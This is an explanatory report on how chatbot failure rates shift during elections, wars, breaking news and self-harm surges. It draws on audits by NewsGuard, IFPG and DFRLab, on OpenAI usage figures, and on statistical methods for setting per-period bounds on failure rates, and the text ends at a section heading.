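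In February 2026, about half of US adults said they used chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). If that share held later in the year, Pew's 8% would be about one chatbot user in six, and the 40% would be four in five. Four in five seems high for chatbots alone, so some respondents may have been thinking of the AI summaries in search results, which 65% of Americans say they encounter at least sometimes.

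Even an accurate survey wouldn't give a developer the traffic mix, because a survey measures the share of people and the mix is the share of requests. Suppose the average user has 60 conversations a month. If 40% of users have one conversation about the election, elections make up 0.4/60, or 0.67%, of the total. If only 8% of users ask but each has five such conversations, the share is the same. The overall failure rate would also be the same, as long as the model answers equally well in both cases. But if 1 election conversation in 1,000 contains a serious error and errors are independent, about 400 in every million users would meet one in the first case. In the second, just under 400 would, but they would come from a group one-fifth the size, so each person in that group would run about five times the risk.

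## Tests of chatbot answers during elections and breaking news

A developer who expects election questions to grow tenfold on Election Day can apply the new shares to old test results, a method called *reweighting*. This works only if the model answers election questions as well in November as it did during the test. Suppose an event also raises topic failure rates, and let $g$ be the largest factor by which any of them grows. Each new share is at most $M$ times the old one and each new failure rate at most $g$ times the old one, so

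$$R' = \sum_k w'_k f'_k \;\le\; \sum_k (M w_k)(g f_k) = M g R$$

If $M$ is 10 and one topic's failure rate doubles ($g = 2$), a bound of 2 failures per 100,000 rises to 40 per 100,000. It would rise to only 20 if the failure rate stayed the same. The developer can get $M$ from logs. To estimate $g$, testers have to ask the same model comparable questions before and during an event, and few do.

### Daily questions during the 2024 election

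In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to 12 models nearly every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for example with "I am a Democrat" in front, for a total of 12,606 prompts. Eight of the models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had no web access. The other four, which could search the web, were a Perplexity model and versions of three of the eight that the researchers connected to Google Search.

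The design helps separate the effect of the news from changes to the models. The campaign should not have affected the answers to 158 of the questions, such as those about how the election process works, but the answers to the other 415 could change with events. A model without web access can't retrieve news, so if its answers change, either the developer changed something, perhaps in response to the news, or the answers vary for some other reason.

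The researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and measured its distance from the model's average answer to the same question. Some answers drifted slowly, while others changed abruptly and stayed changed. GPT-4o's answers jumped on October 2, when OpenAI replaced one version of the model with another. Answers from several Claude and GPT models jumped on September 3, and the researchers found no clear cause. One of these models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was a fixed version that shouldn't have changed. The researchers switched to a new version of the Perplexity model around the same date, so a change in their own setup may explain the jump.

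Answers from models without web access also varied from day to day, even with the randomness setting at zero. Models with web access often varied more, but not always. The researchers cut off every answer at 128 tokens, so many answers from the models with web access ended before they reached the point. This made some of them look more alike than the full answers would have.

The distances show that answers changed, but not whether they got worse. After September 3, a typical answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without web access, described the nominations of Harris and Trump as unconfirmed, although the researchers date Harris's nomination to August 5. An answer that called her nomination unconfirmed became wrong that day, so a model that kept giving the same answer would have failed more often with no change in the distance measure. Cen and colleagues published the full set of answers, so someone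 could still grade the factual ones day by day.

### Accuracy tests before the 2026 midterms

The tests of 2026 did grade accuracy, but their error rates range from zero to nearly half.

The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, published in August, tested ChatGPT and Google AI on routine voter questions, such as how to register and when to vote, in late 2025 and again in early 2026. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* describes a much larger test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). By late October, that test covered 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races. The researchers used Google's autocomplete suggestions verbatim as prompts. Press reports describe two other tests: a study of voting answers in Nix (2026), *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, and a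 review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in Wilkins (2026), *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*.

| Test | Date | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | Late 2025 | Verifiable factual error | 6.9% (Google AI), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United, second round | Early 2026 | Verifiable factual error | 0% |
| Study reported by Nix | Reported in September 2026 | Incomplete or outdated answer | Nearly a third |
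| IFPG, how and when to vote | October 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate fact | 13.9% |
| IFPG, all questions | October 2026 | Clear factual error | 5.1% |
| Voter guides reported by Wilkins | Reported in November 2026 | Wrong basic information | Up to 48% |

Much of the spread comes from what each test counted as a failure. States United found that technically accurate answers were often incomplete, so its 0% failure rate would have been higher if it had counted incomplete answers as failures, as the study that Nix reports did. Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. If a chatbot gets each fact wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, about 40% of guides with ten facts will contain at least one error.

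ChatGPT's failure rate was 0% in early 2026 and 10% when IFPG tested it on voting questions in October. These results do not establish a large within-topic rise as the election approached, because the two tests used different questions and scoring, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between. The drop from 8.2% to 0% between the States United rounds does not measure an event's effect either, because both rounds took place many months before the vote.

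In IFPG's test, results varied more between chatbots than between questions. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in a third of its answers to voting questions, and Copilot did so in a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings that NPR reported, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). In NPR's own test, four of five chatbots produced lists of candidates to vote for when pushed. The developer's rules, rather than factual accuracy, determine whether producing such a list counts as a failure.

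IFPG's results suggest one way the failure rate on election questions could rise without any change in the model. Suppose the model makes errors on 13.9% of questions about how and when to vote and on 3% of other election questions. If questions about how and when to vote grow from 20% to 60% of the total as deadlines approach, the failure rate rises from 5.2% to 9.5%. How serious an error is also depends on the date. Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, which could keep someone from voting only if they asked before the real deadline. IFPG judged that 5.9% of the answers about how and when to vote could mislead a voter in a way that mattered, for example by sending them on the wrong day.

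IFPG planned to ask about election integrity in the final week before the vote, and about winners and legal disputes afterward. Those rounds would cover the election itself, but because they would use new questions, a higher error rate could simply mean that the questions were harder.

### Grok and the wars with Iran

Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, posts its replies publicly, so researchers can study how it answered real users after a sudden event. For *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), the Digital Forensic Research Lab collected about 450,000 Grok posts from June 12 to 15, 2025, the first days of the war. An OpenAI model classified nearly 130,000 of them, or 29%, as related to the conflict. Almost half of those concerned misinformation and verification, such as whether a video was real.

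One AI-generated video appeared to show a destroyed airport in Tel Aviv. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and got 312 replies. At first, 31% of the replies confirmed that it showed damage at the airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied this within the same minute. At about 2:39 p.m., X attached a community note, a correction written by users, and Grok began citing it a minute later. Grok's later replies were more accurate, although some still treated the video as real.

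This is the best evidence that a failure rate can change during an event while the model and the question stay the same. The main difference was the information Grok could find. Users may also have worded their questions differently after the note appeared, but that is unlikely to explain a change within a minute.

The 31% is weak evidence of how Grok answered questions about the war as a whole, because it comes from a single video that DFRLab examined after it went viral. Grok's answers were consistent on another popular claim, that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. It replied more than 170 times that it couldn't verify the story.

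A larger war began on February 28, 2026, when the US and Israel attacked Iran. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that X's head of product called March 2 the platform's busiest day ever. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) tracks how often Grok mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service whose articles ASL19 publishes. Mentions rose from three on February 27 to 147 on February 28 and 214 on March 1. The first two days of the war account for almost two thirds of the 560 mentions up to April 8, so any test that began a week into the war would have missed most of the surge.

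ASL19 describes both accurate and inaccurate replies from Grok but gives no error rate. Its sample is too skewed to estimate one fairly, because it includes only replies that mention a fact-checker, and Grok is probably more accurate when it has found a fact-check.

Some false claims during the 2026 war were also about genuine footage. After a missile killed 160 children and five staff at a school in Minab, some posts claimed that real footage came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. A chatbot that called every video fake would score perfectly on a test made only of fake videos, but it would have been wrong about the Minab footage.

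### Repeated audits by NewsGuard

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has run the longest series of chatbot tests on current events. Each round uses ten false claims spreading online.

In NewsGuard's June 2025 test, 11 chatbots gave 330 answers, of which 94 repeated the false claim, 38 gave no answer and 198 refuted the claim (Talbot and Olson, 2025, *AI False Claims Monitor*). NewsGuard counts both repeating the claim and not answering as failures, so the fail rate was 40%. Talbot and Olson blame the month's breaking news, including the war and the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers. In July the fail rate fell to 25%. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that July had fewer fast-moving events, so fact-checks had time to appear.

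The answers come from only ten claims a month, and some claims are much easier to refute than others, so answers about the same claim are not independent. If the failure rates of individual claims have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the difference between two monthly averages has a standard error of about 9 points, and this 15-point difference could be chance. If all the answers were independent, the difference would be more than four standard errors, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

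NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August, more than in June. NewsGuard attributed this to web search instead of breaking news, which also makes breaking news a less certain explanation.

| Month | Repeated the claim | No answer | Fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 49% |
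| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 40% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 35% |

In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated more than 28% of false claims, about the same as during the war in June, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Breaking news could explain the pattern across audits, but so could some sets of ten claims being harder than others. The audits are now quarterly, so a short event is more likely to fall between two of them than before.

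### Settled and fast-moving questions

Researchers can also compare answers to different questions asked at the same time. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on five criteria, including accuracy, sourcing and context. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a significant accuracy problem in 20%.

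The rates below leave out problems with sourcing.

| Question | Answers with a significant problem |
|---|---|
| Is Trump starting a trade war? | 48% |
| How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake? | 47% |
| Is Viktor Orbán a dictator? | 40% |
| Where is Elon Musk from? | 14% |
| How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in? | 9% |

Each figure is based on roughly 90 answers, enough to show a real difference between the top and bottom of the table. The EBU concludes that the assistants struggle with fast-moving stories, but the question about Orbán concerns an opinion more than a recent event, and the model might have done almost as badly on it a year earlier. The earthquake struck in March, about two months before the test, so the high rate for that question suggests either that answers can stay unreliable long after an event or that death tolls are hard to report correctly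 at any time.

None of this gives a value for $g$, because the EBU didn't ask about the same story before and after it began to change. Each of its questions also asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which few members of the public would do.

### Why answers get worse during an event

The simplest cause is that the facts are newer than the model's training data, as with Harris's nomination. Web search can fix this only if it finds a correct report. In the first hours after a sudden event there may be none, and false reports may already be widespread. Six days after posts claimed that a Chinese military cargo plane had flown into Iran, six of the 11 chatbots in the June 2025 audit repeated the claim. Established newspapers, including The Telegraph, had also published it, so a chatbot that used only well-known outlets could still have repeated it.

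A model can also draw a false conclusion from accurate reports. When users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv, it concluded that the video was real, citing news organizations that had correctly reported Iranian strikes.

A third cause is a question that assumes a rumor is true. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 test with NewsGuard that covered 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The researchers asked one neutral question about each story and one that assumed it was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots refuted the false stories about three quarters of the time, and all six corrected the question about the monastery. Meta AI did worse when asked about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally. It attributed the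 claim to a French magazine that had never published it, and its answer included doubts only in the sixth paragraph. If a rumor spreads during an event, more people will probably ask questions that assume it is true, but none of these tests measured how many.

Events also produce wording that no earlier test contained. Cen and colleagues began with questions about Biden and Trump, and had to add Harris two days after Biden left the race. A developer who had finished testing a week earlier would have had no questions about Harris as a presidential candidate. The form of a question can change which sources a chatbot uses. When IFPG's researchers asked about attacks on Democratic candidates, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4% of citations, and the share of partisan outlets rose.

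An analyst can treat some of these changes as a mix shift within the topic. Let $q$ be the fraction of questions on a topic for which no reliable answer is online yet, and let the model fail at rate $f_{\text{new}}$ on those and $f_{\text{old}}$ on the rest:

$$f = q f_{\text{new}} + (1-q) f_{\text{old}}$$

Suppose the model fails on 30% of the new questions and 1% of the old ones. If $q$ rises from 0.01 to 0.5 on the first day of a war, the failure rate on the topic rises from 1.3% to 15.5%, then falls again as reporters publish corrections. This would fit what happened to Grok's replies when the community note appeared. To use the formula, the developer still needs new tests to measure $f_{\text{new}}$ on questions that didn't exist before the event.

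Even during an event, most testers can't grade chatbot answers immediately, because they first need to know the right answer. NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 stories in the NPR test, some of which were months old, so the chatbots could find the fact-checks too. Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whom NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools are wrong more often when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful. Tests that start with published fact-checks therefore probably understate failure rates in the first hours after news breaks. Researchers can avoid this problem by saving real conversations and grading them later, as DFRLab did.

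### Changes to the model between rounds

Developers change their products between test rounds, and these changes can affect the results more than an event does. NewsGuard's figures for August 2024 and August 2025 differ mainly because chatbots gained web search and stopped declining to answer. The share of answers that repeated a false claim almost doubled, but the fail rate, which also counts refusals, fell from 49% to 35%. Among answers that were not refusals, the share that repeated the claim rose from 26% to 35%. Whether the chatbots got better or worse therefore depends on whether a refusal counts as a failure, and many people would prefer a refusal when a breaking story has no reliable coverage.

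Averages can also hide large changes in single products. Perplexity repeated none of the false claims in August 2024 and 46% of them a year later, according to Euronews (2025). Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) reports that Mistral's rate stayed at 37%. In the BBC's part of the EBU study, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between two rounds. That improvement probably came from better products, as no event explains it.

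Developers may also fix the specific failures that testers show them. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. If NPR repeated the test with the same questions, it would find fewer failures, even if the products handled new rumors as badly as before.

A tester can use difference-in-differences, as the researchers did with the state primaries, by asking about the event and about something unrelated, both before and during the event. Subtracting the change in one failure rate from the change in the other removes the effect of a model update if the update changes both rates by the same amount. Cen and colleagues' results show that it might not. On about September 24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers changed abruptly on questions that campaign news could affect but not on the others. The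 change appeared only in the version without web access, so new campaign coverage could not have caused it. A tester who relied on the subtraction alone would have wrongly attributed the change to the campaign.

### Audit results and real traffic

Auditors choose questions that chatbots are likely to get wrong, so the failure rates they report can't be used as estimates for all questions on a topic. Google made this objection to NPR's test, calling the queries "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. IFPG's questions are closer to what people ask, since they come from popular searches. But a list of popular searches doesn't show how often each one occurs, and people may word a chatbot request differently from a search.

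Elections and voting made up about 5% of US Claude conversations on Election Day, but it would be meaningless to multiply that share by IFPG's average error rate of 13.9% for questions about how and when to vote. The result would be about 700 errors per 100,000 conversations, but most of the election conversations may have been about candidates or results, and the 13.9% is an average over seven products.

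A small growth factor in an audit of difficult questions is weak evidence that the factor is small for the ordinary questions that make up most of the traffic. NewsGuard's fail rate was 1.6 times as high in June 2025 as in July, so a developer who takes only the growth factor from the audit might set $g$ to 1.6 and raise a bound of 20 per 100,000 to 32. But a failure rate of 25%, typical of hard questions, can grow at most fourfold, because it can't exceed 100%. On a topic where the model normally fails 1 time in 1,000, the rate could grow 100-fold and still be only 10%.

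## Medical and self-harm requests over the year and after shocks

Very few chatbot messages concern self-harm, but a bad reply can contribute to someone's death, so developers track these failures separately. Ordinary medical questions are far more common. AI companies have published figures on how often people raise each subject, but very little about how this varies over time.

### Share of users and share of messages

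The main source on self-harm is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It also gives figures for two related problems, and OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) gives figures for healthcare.

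| Subject | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit planning or intent only) | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Healthcare | 25% | over 5% |

The share of users counts each person once a week, however much they write. The share of messages also depends on how many they send:

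$$\text{message share} = \text{user share} \times \frac{\text{messages on the topic per affected user}}{\text{messages per average user}}$$

In July 2025, about 700 million people a week sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages, according to Chatterji and colleagues. At OpenAI's rates, about 1 million of those people would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, and 9 million messages would contain some sign of suicidal thoughts. That is nearly nine messages per person, but the true number is probably lower because the message count also includes messages from people who gave only implicit signs.

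Only the message share can serve as a weight in the overall failure rate. The user share is more useful for estimating how many people need help, but it depends on the length of the period. Over a year it would stay at 0.15% if the same people returned every week, and could reach 7.8% if the people were different each week.

OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can greatly affect the results. Suppose half of the messages its classifier flags are false alarms, which would take only one false alarm per 4,000 harmless messages. If the number of genuine cases then doubled, the flagged share would rise by only 50%, from 0.05% to 0.075%.

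### How often the model responds as intended

OpenAI tested its October 2025 model on more than 1,000 difficult self-harm conversations, and its automated grader rated 91% of the responses compliant with the company's guidelines, compared with 77% for the previous version. The company chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, so the remaining 9% isn't an estimate of failures in ordinary traffic. For ordinary traffic, OpenAI gives only a relative figure, a 65% reduction in responses that don't fully comply, which could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

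Scores on hard tests also depend heavily on the prompts. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable responses to messages about self-harm intent rose from 87.4% for the August version to 93.3% for the October version. Sixteen days later, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), both versions scored 89.3%. OpenAI described the later test set as new and more challenging, so the change in prompts probably explains why the improvement disappeared.

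OpenAI's 2026 updates contain no new estimate of how common these conversations are. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. If the rate were still 0.15%, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 models scored about 93% on difficult self-harm prompts, compared with 84.6% for GPT-5.3 Instant.

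### Health questions by hour and season

Health always ranked first on phones in the 2025 Copilot study by Costa-Gomes and colleagues. Conversations about personal growth and wellness increased before Valentine's Day, but this is harder to interpret because the category combines mental health with self-improvement. The increase could have come from lonely people, people hoping to impress a date, or both.

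In a later Microsoft study, *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026 by purpose. General health information made up 40.7%, questions about symptoms 10.9% and emotional wellbeing 3.9%. The shares for symptoms and emotional wellbeing rose in the evening and at night, while those for medical paperwork and academic research fell.

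Microsoft AI's *Health Check* reports that emotional wellbeing accounted for 5.2% of health conversations at night and 4.3% in the evening, compared with 3.4% earlier in the day. Within health conversations, the growth ratio from daytime to night is therefore about 1.5. The ratio for all traffic would be higher if health's own share also rose at night, but Microsoft didn't publish that share by hour. The category includes routine advice about stress as well as urgent problems, so it can't be used to measure self-harm requests. The data also cover only January, so they can't be used to estimate seasonal changes.

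OpenAI reports that seven in ten US health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. This figure alone doesn't show a surge when clinics close. If people asked at a constant rate, 62.5% of conversations would fall outside those nine hours, or 73% if clinic hours exclude weekends. To find out whether health's share of traffic rises after hours, one would need the same percentage for all conversations.

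Questions about health insurance should be seasonal, since Americans who buy their own coverage usually choose a plan during an enrollment period that begins in November. OpenAI counted 1.6 million to 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, a range of less than 20%. This range doesn't show how much enrollment affects the number of messages, because the weeks aren't dated. Comparing a count from October with one from December would be more informative.

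The share of conversations about health also varies between countries. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) puts it at 5.4% in Pakistan, 6.7% in Nigeria, 7.1% in India and 11.6% in Brazil. A worldwide average could therefore hide a large change in one country, such as a rise in health conversations during a dengue outbreak.

### Who writes at night

Part of the nightly change could come from different people being awake. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) uses the ChatGPT histories of 766 people who also completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about depression symptoms. The 195 people with at least moderate symptoms had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the other participants. In the group with at least moderate symptoms, 5.7% of conversations were about mental health,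 compared with 3.1% for the others.

At these rates, people with at least moderate symptoms would account for about a third of night conversations in the sample and a quarter of all conversations. If each group's rate of discussing mental health were the same at every hour, this difference would make the topic's share of conversations only about 5% higher at night than over the whole day. Microsoft found an increase of about 50% in its emotional wellbeing category. The products and categories differ, but the size of the gap suggests that people also ask about different things at night.

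Among people with at least six months of activity, those with more symptoms had more months in which mental health exceeded 5% of their conversations. This shows that heavy use recurs, but not whether it recurs at the same time each year. The PHQ-8 also omits the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts. Sehgal and colleagues didn't validate the labels a language model assigned to the conversations.

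### No published record for self-harm

No AI company has published the number or share of self-harm conversations by month, hour or event, and academic research doesn't provide these figures either. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people who use AI for support during distress, notes that comparatively little is known about AI use by people with suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI probably has enough data to produce such a record. Its Signals project classifies a million messages a month, of which about 500 would show signs of suicidal thoughts at the 2025 rate. With 500 in each of two months, the ratio between them would have a standard error of about 6% from chance alone, so a 20% difference would be clear but a 10% difference could easily be noise. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling would require about 47,000 messages from each period.

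However, none of the seven topics in Signals covers self-harm separately. Rijo also notes that the sample excludes people who have deleted their accounts or don't allow OpenAI to train on their data. People who discuss suicidal thoughts may be especially likely to do either.

### Indirect evidence from deaths, crisis lines and searches

Suicide data can suggest when self-harm messages to chatbots might increase. Suicides in many northern countries peak in spring or early summer, not at Christmas. The difference is fairly small; in the United States, the highest month typically has roughly 10% to 20% more suicides per day than the lowest.

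Contacts with crisis lines can change much faster. In the days after the actor Robin Williams died in August 2014, calls to the US national suicide prevention line rose to roughly two or three times their usual number (Ramchand, Cohen and colleagues, 2019, *Increases in Demand for Crisis and Other Suicide Prevention Services After a Celebrity Suicide*). Suicides were about 10% higher than expected over the rest of the year (Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes, 2018, *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams in the US*).

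Elections can have a similar effect on particular groups. The Trevor Project, a charity that runs crisis services for LGBTQ+ young people in the US, reported that contacts rose by nearly 700% the day after the 2024 presidential election. That is about eight times as high as in previous weeks, but the charity serves a group with an unusually strong reason to worry about the result.

Calls can also increase when suicides don't. In 2017 the rapper Logic released a song named after the national line's phone number. Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021) found that over the 34 days when the song received the most attention, calls were 6.9% higher than expected and suicides 5.5% lower. News reports about a celebrity's suicide often include the number too, which would increase calls to the line without necessarily increasing messages to a chatbot.

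Web searches are a closer comparison, because people type them in private and don't need a phone number. In the 19 days after the release of the television series *13 Reasons Why*, which depicts a teenager's suicide, US searches about suicide were 19% higher than expected (Ayers, Althouse and colleagues, 2017, *Internet Searches for Suicide Following the Release of 13 Reasons Why*). Some of those searches probably came from viewers looking up the series or its subject, and a chatbot would receive such questions too.

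Outbreaks can have much larger effects on narrow medical topics. *Internet Searches for Unproven COVID-19 Therapies in the United States* (Liu, Caputi and colleagues, 2020) found that searches for buying hydroxychloroquine rose by 1,389%, or about 15-fold, after public figures promoted the drug. Health as a whole can't grow that much on ChatGPT, because it makes up 5% of messages and would reach 100% after a 20-fold increase. A developer would therefore need to track unproven treatments as a separate topic to see the change. The best answers might also change during the outbreak, as they do with breaking news.

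The number of people who are ill is also a poor guide to the number who ask medical questions. News coverage can make healthy people search for symptoms. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from searches, at one point predicted more than twice the official share of doctor visits for flu-like illness (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, *The Parable of Google Flu*, 2014).

These figures all describe changes in counts. A category's share of chatbot traffic also depends on how many other messages people send. If self-harm messages rose by 10% in early summer while the end of school cut total traffic by 6%, their share would rise by 17%.

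### What happens if self-harm messages double for a week

Messages that show signs of suicidal thoughts could plausibly double for one week, given the crisis-line evidence, though nobody has measured such a doubling on a chatbot. In a week with 18 billion messages, they would rise from 9 million to 18 million, or from 0.05% to 0.1% of the total. The effect on failures depends on how often the model fails on these messages, which OpenAI hasn't published for ordinary traffic.

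Williams and colleagues give a rate of 3.7 flagged self-harm replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. If every flagged reply answered one of the 50 messages per 100,000 with signs of suicidal thoughts, the model failed on 7.4% of those messages. This estimate is rough, and the true rate is probably lower, because some of the flagged replies must have answered other messages, such as requests for fiction. But the failure count would be higher if it also included replies that failed to direct someone to help.

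| Assumed failure rate on self-harm messages | Self-harm failures per 100,000 messages of all kinds, ordinary week | Same, doubled week | Extra failures in the doubled week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.1 | 9,000 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 90,000 |
| 7.4% | 3.7 | 7.4 | about 670,000 |

The rate of self-harm failures doubles in every row, but the overall failure rate may barely change. Adding the violent and sexual content that Williams and colleagues measured brings the total to 127.6 flagged replies per 100,000, if no reply is counted twice. A week in which the self-harm failure rate doubles raises that total to about 131, an increase of 3%. A developer who monitored only the total would probably overlook this increase. Over a year, one such week raises the average rate of self-harm failures by about 2%.

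The number of people affected depends on whether more people are writing or the same people are writing more. If twice as many people write, about 2 million show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent that week instead of 1 million, and each is as likely as before to receive a bad reply. If the same people write twice as much, the number stays at 1 million, but each is nearly twice as likely to receive at least one bad reply, provided failures are rare and independent.

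A provider could have trouble seeing the extra failures even in its own logs. OpenAI says its measurements on live traffic can detect changes in what users do, but that its small pre-launch trials have wide error bars because failures are so rare. At 3.7 failures per 100,000 replies, a provider would need about 640,000 replies from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

### Messages that are harder to recognize

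The calculation assumes the model handles the extra messages as well as the usual ones. It might do worse if people in acute crisis write less clearly. No published study compares how the same people write in a crisis and at other times, so the evidence comes from tests of how models handle different kinds of messages.

Chatbots do fairly well when someone states the problem openly. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) describes a test with 15 opening messages, ranging from a passive wish to die to an announcement of suicide that day. If a chatbot didn't refer the person to help, the researchers sent another message of the same severity, up to a total of five messages. Every conversation eventually led to a referral. In this test the most urgent messages were also among the most explicit, so an acute crisis doesn't necessarily make a message harder to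 recognize.

Indirect messages are harder to interpret because their meaning can depend on what came before. A question about a medicine may be routine on its own but worrying after several messages about hopelessness. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes warning signs that are subtle or spread over several conversations. To catch them, OpenAI gave ChatGPT short, temporary notes about earlier safety concerns.

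With the changes described in that article, safe responses improved by 50% in long self-harm conversations and by 39% in tests that spread the signs over several conversations. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. Either way, the earlier model gave an unsafe response in at least a third of the long-conversation tests, which were deliberately difficult. OpenAI also describes its newer GPT-6 Astra as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol when the risk comes from context instead of an explicit request.

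In the donated histories, Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT directed people to professional help about equally often whether or not they had at least moderate symptoms of depression (16.9% and 16.0% of the health and mental health exchanges examined). People with more symptoms disclosed more and sought support more often, but a pattern visible over months may not stand out in a single message.

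Suppose a model fails on 20% of indirect self-harm messages and 0.5% of open ones. If the indirect share rises from 10% to 30% during a crisis, the failure rate for the topic rises from 2.45% to 6.35%. If the number of self-harm messages also doubles, failures increase about fivefold. If the logs relied on a classifier that recognized every open message but only half of the indirect ones, they would show a 1.8-fold increase in messages instead of a doubling. An audit of flagged messages would also miss half of the replies to indirect messages, which are the most likely to be bad.

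The topic failure rate could also fall while the number of failures rises. This could happen after a celebrity's death if many of the additional messages come from people who say plainly that they are grieving or worried about a friend.

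## Whether to set bounds by period, and what each method costs

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a chatbot fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests. They can test it once on the year's average traffic, or test it again in every period. They can also test each topic once, then either reweight the results to match each period's traffic or use the worst topic's result as the overall bound. These methods require anywhere from a few hundred thousand to many millions of prompts, and each depends on an assumption that the test can't check.

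### One test for the year or one a month

By the 3/n rule, about 300,000 prompts without a failure are enough for an annual bound. The developer has to sample them in proportion to each day's traffic. Since the year hasn't happened yet, the prompts must come from last year's logs, and the bound holds only if this year's mix of prompts is similar.

Few models stay in service for a year. The conversations that Williams and colleagues sampled span about 14 weeks for GPT-5, four for GPT-5.1 and seven for GPT-5.2, with almost no gap between one model's period and the next. An annual bound therefore has to describe either a service that uses several models, each tested separately, or what would happen if one model stayed in use all year.

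For monthly bounds, the developer must test 300,000 prompts from each month's traffic, or 3.6 million in total, without a failure. Each bound has 95% confidence on its own, but the chance that at least one of the twelve is wrong can be much higher than 5%. If the true failure rate were just above 1 in 100,000 all year, each month's test would still have a 5% chance of finding no failures, and the developer would have a 46% chance of publishing at least one false bound.

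To keep that chance below 5%, they can allow each month a 0.05/12, or 0.42%, chance of error (a Bonferroni correction). The 3 in the 3/n rule then becomes 5.5, which requires about 548,000 prompts per month, or 6.6 million per year. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which sets separate error limits for different roles in an AI agent's tool calls, also divides the allowed chance of error equally. In its experiments, this worked as well as a division fitted to the data.

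A developer who commits in advance to publish nothing unless all 3.6 million prompts pass doesn't need the correction, because if any month's failure rate were above 1 in 100,000, the chance of every prompt passing would be less than 5%. But even a model with a true failure rate of 1 in a million would pass all 3.6 million prompts only 3% of the time.

These are large tests. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. Monthly bounds also use up prompts that could tighten the annual bound. With 3.6 million clean prompts, the developer could support an annual bound of 1 in 1.2 million. But because monthly prompts come from the month in question, the developer can detect changes within topics as well as shifts in the mix of topics, though the result may arrive too late to help that month's users.

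### Reweighting and the worst topic

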